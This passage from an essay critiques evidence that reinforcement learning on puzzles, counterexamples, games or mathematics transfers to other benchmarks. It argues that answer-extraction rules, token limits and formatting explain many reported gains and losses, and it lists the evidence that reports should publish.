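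Differences between evaluations add to the uncertainty. All four runs start from the same model, so the first scores in each column should be nearly the same, but on MATH500 they range from 36.4% to 41.8%. The model trained only on mathematics scores 82.8% on MATH500 instead of 66.3% when Yang and colleagues compare training on one domain with training on two. That 16.5-point difference is almost as large as the gain from puzzle training.

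Rescoring the MATH500 outputs from the start and end of training with an extractor that also reads unboxed answers would largely settle whether the gains come from answer format or better reasoning. If the model became better at mathematics, the gains should remain. A stricter test would also reward logic answers in a format that the MATH500 harness doesn't read. Reasoning that transfers from logic to mathematics should still raise the MATH500 score under the more lenient extractor, but a shared answer format could no longer raise it.

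### Counterexamples and a base score of 13%

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, tried to rule out answer format as an explanation. They took true theorems from algebra and real analysis and removed one condition from each, which usually makes the statement false. They trained Qwen3-4B to write a counterexample as a one-line Python expression that a program could check. The model learned from 1,000 examples before going through RLVR on about 3,500 problems. The tests were ordinary mathematics benchmarks, so the claim is about transfer within mathematics, from disproving statements to solving problems.

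| Test | Questions | Before training | After example answers | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 83% | 82% | 88% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| College mathematics from MMLU | 100 | 34% | 54% | 72% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0% | 7% | 8% |

The RLVR column shows scores after training with a reward that depended only on whether the counterexample contradicted the conclusion. A second reward, which also gave partial credit, produced similar scores on these four tests.

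Zouak and colleagues attribute the gains to transfer because all the models received the same prompt and the training data contained neither these benchmarks nor their answer formats. They concede that part of the MATH500 rise is format adaptation, since the base model scored 13% largely because it did not follow the answer template. Finally, they rely on GSM8K, where the base model already formatted its answers correctly and its score rose only after RLVR.

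The first step doesn't work because a model can learn to finish and commit to an answer even from training that uses a different format, so identical prompts do not remove a format gain. The second step is right, but the fault may not be the one given. On a separate test with true theorems, the base model gave no verdict on 62% of the questions because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. If the same happened on the benchmarks, its score should be lowest where problems take longest to solve. Its scores fit this pattern, at 83% on grade-school problems, 13% on MATH500 and 0% on AIME. Different answer templates could also explain some of these differences, but counting the cut-off outputs would separate the two causes.

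The GSM8K gain is much better evidence. Five points on 1,319 questions is clearly more than noise, and the result held across four training runs with different random seeds. But a score of 83% shows only that the harness could read at least 83% of the answers. If about 6% of the base model's outputs contained no readable answer and the RLVR model finished nearly all of its outputs, that difference could account for the 5 points. RLVR limited each output to 1,024 tokens, so it directly rewarded finishing quickly.

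Despite their concession, Zouak and colleagues later call the 52-point rise on MATH500 some of the strongest evidence that counterexample training improves general mathematical reasoning. They also call the 42-point rise after the first stage a substantial improvement in mathematical competence. But GSM8K scores did not change after that stage, which is hard to explain if competence rose that much.

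Their test with true theorems shows how much such a base score can depend on the grading rule. They gave each model 347 true theorems in the same form as the training problems and counted how often it recognized them as true. They used a strict rule that accepted only a stated verdict and a permissive rule that took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the output, even in unfinished reasoning.

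| Model | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 86% |
| After example answers | 0% | 0% |
| After RLVR | 65% | 69% |
| Change from RLVR's starting base model | +38 points | −17 points |

Whether training appears to have helped or hurt depends on the answer-extraction rule. The permissive rule is too generous, since every theorem was true and any stray "true" at the end earned credit. But the strict rule marks the base model wrong for running out of tokens. Under both rules, the first stage made the model stop calling theorems true and RLVR reversed this, which is the study's main finding.

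Zouak and colleagues deserve credit for publishing both columns. Their evaluation records also contain each full response, so anyone can rescore the MATH500 and GSM8K outputs without running a model.

### When unread answers look like lost ability

A change in answer format can hide real transfer as easily as it can make transfer appear where there is none. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for the view that gains from reinforcement learning stay close to the training domain. The study compared 18 released models with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains each model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

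Both averages depend on a few pairs with implausible scores. One pair involves TabFact, where a model decides whether a table supports a statement, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Trained model | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B | TabFact | 64.2% | 7.1% |
| Absolute Zero Coder 14B | TabFact | 4.3% | 64.7% |
| Absolute Zero Coder 7B | MBPP, short Python programs | 0.5% | 76.8% |
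| Absolute Zero Coder 7B | GSM8K | 11.4% | 80.1% |

A model that really chose the wrong answer 93% of the time would have to know the tables well, because reversing its answers would make it right 93% of the time. More likely, the harness found an answer in at most 14% of the Skywork model's outputs and at most 9% of the 14B base model's. The 7B base model's 0.5% on MBPP is just as suspicious, because the smaller 3B model from the same family scored 67.3%.

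Answers the extractor failed to read would look like a loss of ability in the first row and a gain in the other three. Hu and colleagues describe how they checked answers during training but do not name the extractor they used for evaluation, so this explanation remains an inference from the scores.

Four pairs changed by more than 20 points outside their training domains, and three of them fell. Without those four, the average out-of-domain change is −0.3 points instead of −3.19. Leaving out the two larger Absolute Zero models lowers the in-domain average from 2.87 to −0.2. Dropping extreme results is crude, since some may be genuine, but it shows that the headline contrast between in-domain and out-of-domain averages doesn't describe a typical pair.

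The weighting makes this worse because larger benchmarks count for more. The 7B Absolute Zero model's out-of-domain average fell by 23.3 points even though its scores rose on six of the nine tests, some by more than 50 points. Its score on LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks, fell by 44.2 points. For the average to fall so far, LegalBench must have at least two fifths of the weight.

Hu and colleagues also found that models trained on programming improved more at mathematics (15.4 points on average) than at programming (9.5 points), which they interpreted as transfer between similar kinds of reasoning. These averages cover five models, including the two larger Absolute Zero models. In the controlled part of the study, however, training on programming lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 74.7% to 70.0%.

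The controlled part of the study is better evidence overall. Hu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already reasons at length, and trained separate copies on mathematics, programming and knowledge-based subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Mathematics training raised accuracy by 3.13 points on mathematics and lowered it by 1.81 points on everything else. The starting model scored well above chance on TabFact, so most of its answers were readable.

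Even this loss doesn't show a general failure to transfer, because scores rose on eight of the 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, including the medical test PubMedQA and most of the programming tests. The largest fall by far was 7.3 points on the financial test FinBen, which probably accounts for the negative total. An auditor would want to read some FinBen outputs before concluding that mathematics training made the model worse at finance.

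Another result in the study suggests that answer format affected the scores. The main mathematics model scored 87.1% on MATH500 after one pass through its data, up from 84.2%. A separately listed checkpoint, also after one pass, scored 72.6% on MATH500 but did better than the main model on GSM8K, AIME and AMC. Given its results on those three tests, the checkpoint's drop of about 12 points from 84.2% may just reflect a change in how it writes its answers.

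### The same mathematics data, two model families

The method used to read answers from a model's output may also affect the comparison between reinforcement learning and training on example answers. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning transfer better across domains than those trained on examples. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reused the 48,000 mathematics problems from that study to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT by RLVR.

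Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of 14 benchmarks and Gemma on only four. The table shows five of these 14 benchmarks. The harness scored the first two in the table by comparing likelihoods.

| Test | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HEAD-QA, healthcare exams | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
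| CoQA, questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| ToolUse, calls to software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Gains on the two likelihood-scored tests, HEAD-QA and MC-TACO, can't come from better answer formatting. Both models' scores changed by less than one point on HEAD-QA. On MC-TACO, Qwen gained 13.5 points but Gemma lost 8.4. The model judges whether an answer is plausible in MC-TACO, so part of each change may come from a shift towards saying yes or no. Separate accuracies for plausible and implausible answers would show whether that happened.

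By contrast, the largest gain for each model was on CoQA, which scores responses by how closely their words match a short reference answer. A model that gives the right answer and then keeps writing gets a low score, so much of Qwen's 42-point gain could come from stopping sooner.

Some of the losses also come from answer format. Cheng and colleagues describe a ToolUse example in which the untrained Qwen model made one correct request for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same request, then invented further interaction and repeated it, and the harness marked the response wrong. This is a real fault for a user, but the model still called the right tool. In a second example, from HaluEval, the trained model used the required format but made a genuine error, accepting a false claim about which of two magazines started first.

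Cheng and colleagues also trained both models on 40,000 example solutions. Each then scored exactly 0.0% on a science test and on HaluEval, where the only possible answers are yes and no. The harness was almost certainly failing to extract these models' answers, as with the zeros under the simple-evals extractor, so the scores don't show that the training damaged the models.

The token limit may have contributed to Qwen's sharp drops on all the science, tool and safety tests, since the models had learned from long solutions and these tests allowed only 4,096 tokens. With 32,768 tokens, Qwen rose from 42.4% to 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond, ahead of the 47.3% from RLVR. The limit can't explain the HaluEval result, because that test also allowed 32,768 tokens. But until someone rescores these outputs, the results are weak evidence that learning from examples makes a model forget more than reinforcement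 learning does.

The best sign of transfer in this study comes from BoxNet, a planning task that neither model could do well. After mathematics training, the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's share rose from 16% to 30%, although its single-attempt score fell slightly. With so many attempts, format is unlikely to explain these gains.

### One scoring procedure for games, mathematics and programming

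In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems by giving every model the same test. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on either 100 text-based games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. Each copy then answered the same 3,100 questions three times, with the same prompt, limit and extractor. The questions came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems.

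| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The model trained on games scored 1.19 points higher than the model trained on mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. The interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. Each model comes from a single run, and another run could easily move a score by a point. The order also depends on the token limit. These results are for 32,768 tokens, and the mathematics model was ahead at about 2,000 and 8,000.

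Scoring every model with the same extractor makes the comparison fairer but not neutral. The harness looked for an answer between special tags and counted malformed answers as wrong, which favored whichever training best taught the model to follow formatting instructions. Rescoring the answers more leniently would show how large that advantage was.

The whole gain over the base model could come from more answers finishing within the token limit. Game training cut the share of outputs that hit the limit from 22.55% to 6.54%, a fall of 16 points, while accuracy rose by 7.44 points. If 46% of the newly finished answers were correct, they alone would account for that rise. Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause. They note that mathematics and programming training also reduced cut-offs, so finishing more answers does not by itself explain why the three kinds of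 training differ.

Some evidence suggests that the gain from training on games doesn't come only from the model finishing more of its answers. The gain was 9.2 points with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 8.4 with 16,000 and 7.4 with 32,000. If the base model's only problem were running out of tokens, quadrupling the limit should have removed more of the gain. But a base model that gets stuck repeating itself won't finish under any limit, so rerunning the cut-off questions might not settle the matter, while reading a sample of the cut-off answers would.

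The gain did not extend to harder tests. On 183 competition mathematics problems, with up to 65,500 tokens, the game-trained model scored 78.42% and the base model 78.55%. Scores on two software engineering tests showed no clear change.

### The claims side by side

| Claim | Checks passed | Checks failed or in doubt | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo: mathematics training helps on MMLU | released models; known origin of the scoring code | no public MMLU script | original outputs, or a rerun with the original prompt and temperature |
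| Yang and colleagues: four kinds of training all help mathematics | same starting model and training settings | GPQA starts far below chance; MATH500 scores differ between evaluations | extraction rates and a lenient score at the first and last steps |
| Zouak and colleagues: counterexample training helps general mathematics | four training runs; full responses saved; two scorings of the theorem test | base score of 13% on MATH500 | a second scoring of MATH500 and GSM8K; number of cut-off outputs |
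| Hu and colleagues: gains mostly stay in the training domain | many model pairs; controlled training runs | true/false scores near zero, before training in one pair and after it in another | name of the evaluation extractor; extraction rates for each model |
| Cheng and colleagues: transfer depends on the model and the test | two model families; two tests scored by likelihood | exact zeros after training on examples | a second scoring of the zeros; longer limits on short-limit tests |
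| Creus Castanyer and colleagues: games transfer better than mathematics | one procedure for all models; paired intervals; cut-offs counted | 22.55% of base outputs reach the limit; one training run each | a lenient score; repeated training runs |

The missing evidence listed in the third column could change the size of the result in every row, and its sign in at least three, but the claims may still be true. The GSM8K gain from counterexample training and the BoxNet gains may well be real, and mathematics training may in fact fail to help with law.

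### The least a report should contain

Most of these doubts would disappear if developers published four things with each gain. Lyu recommends the first three.

1. The extractor behind each number, with its version and any fallback rules. "Based on Qwen2.5-Math" is not enough when fourteen lines of code can change a gain by 12 points.
2. The extraction rate for the base model, next to the one for the trained model, and the number of outputs from each that reached the token limit without an answer.
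3. A second scoring of the same outputs, with an extractor that reads answers both in boxes and in the text. If the two gains differ, the report should give both.
4. The saved outputs, including the complete prompts. With these, other people can apply an extractor that the developers did not think of, or read a sample themselves.

The fourth takes the most work to provide. Lyu published a digital fingerprint of each of 264 output files but could attach only eight to the paper because the rest exceeded the size limit. The rest are available on request. A developer who can't host everything could still publish a random sample of a few hundred questions with both models' outputs. Such a sample would have been enough to show whether the Skywork model had really lost its ability to read a table.
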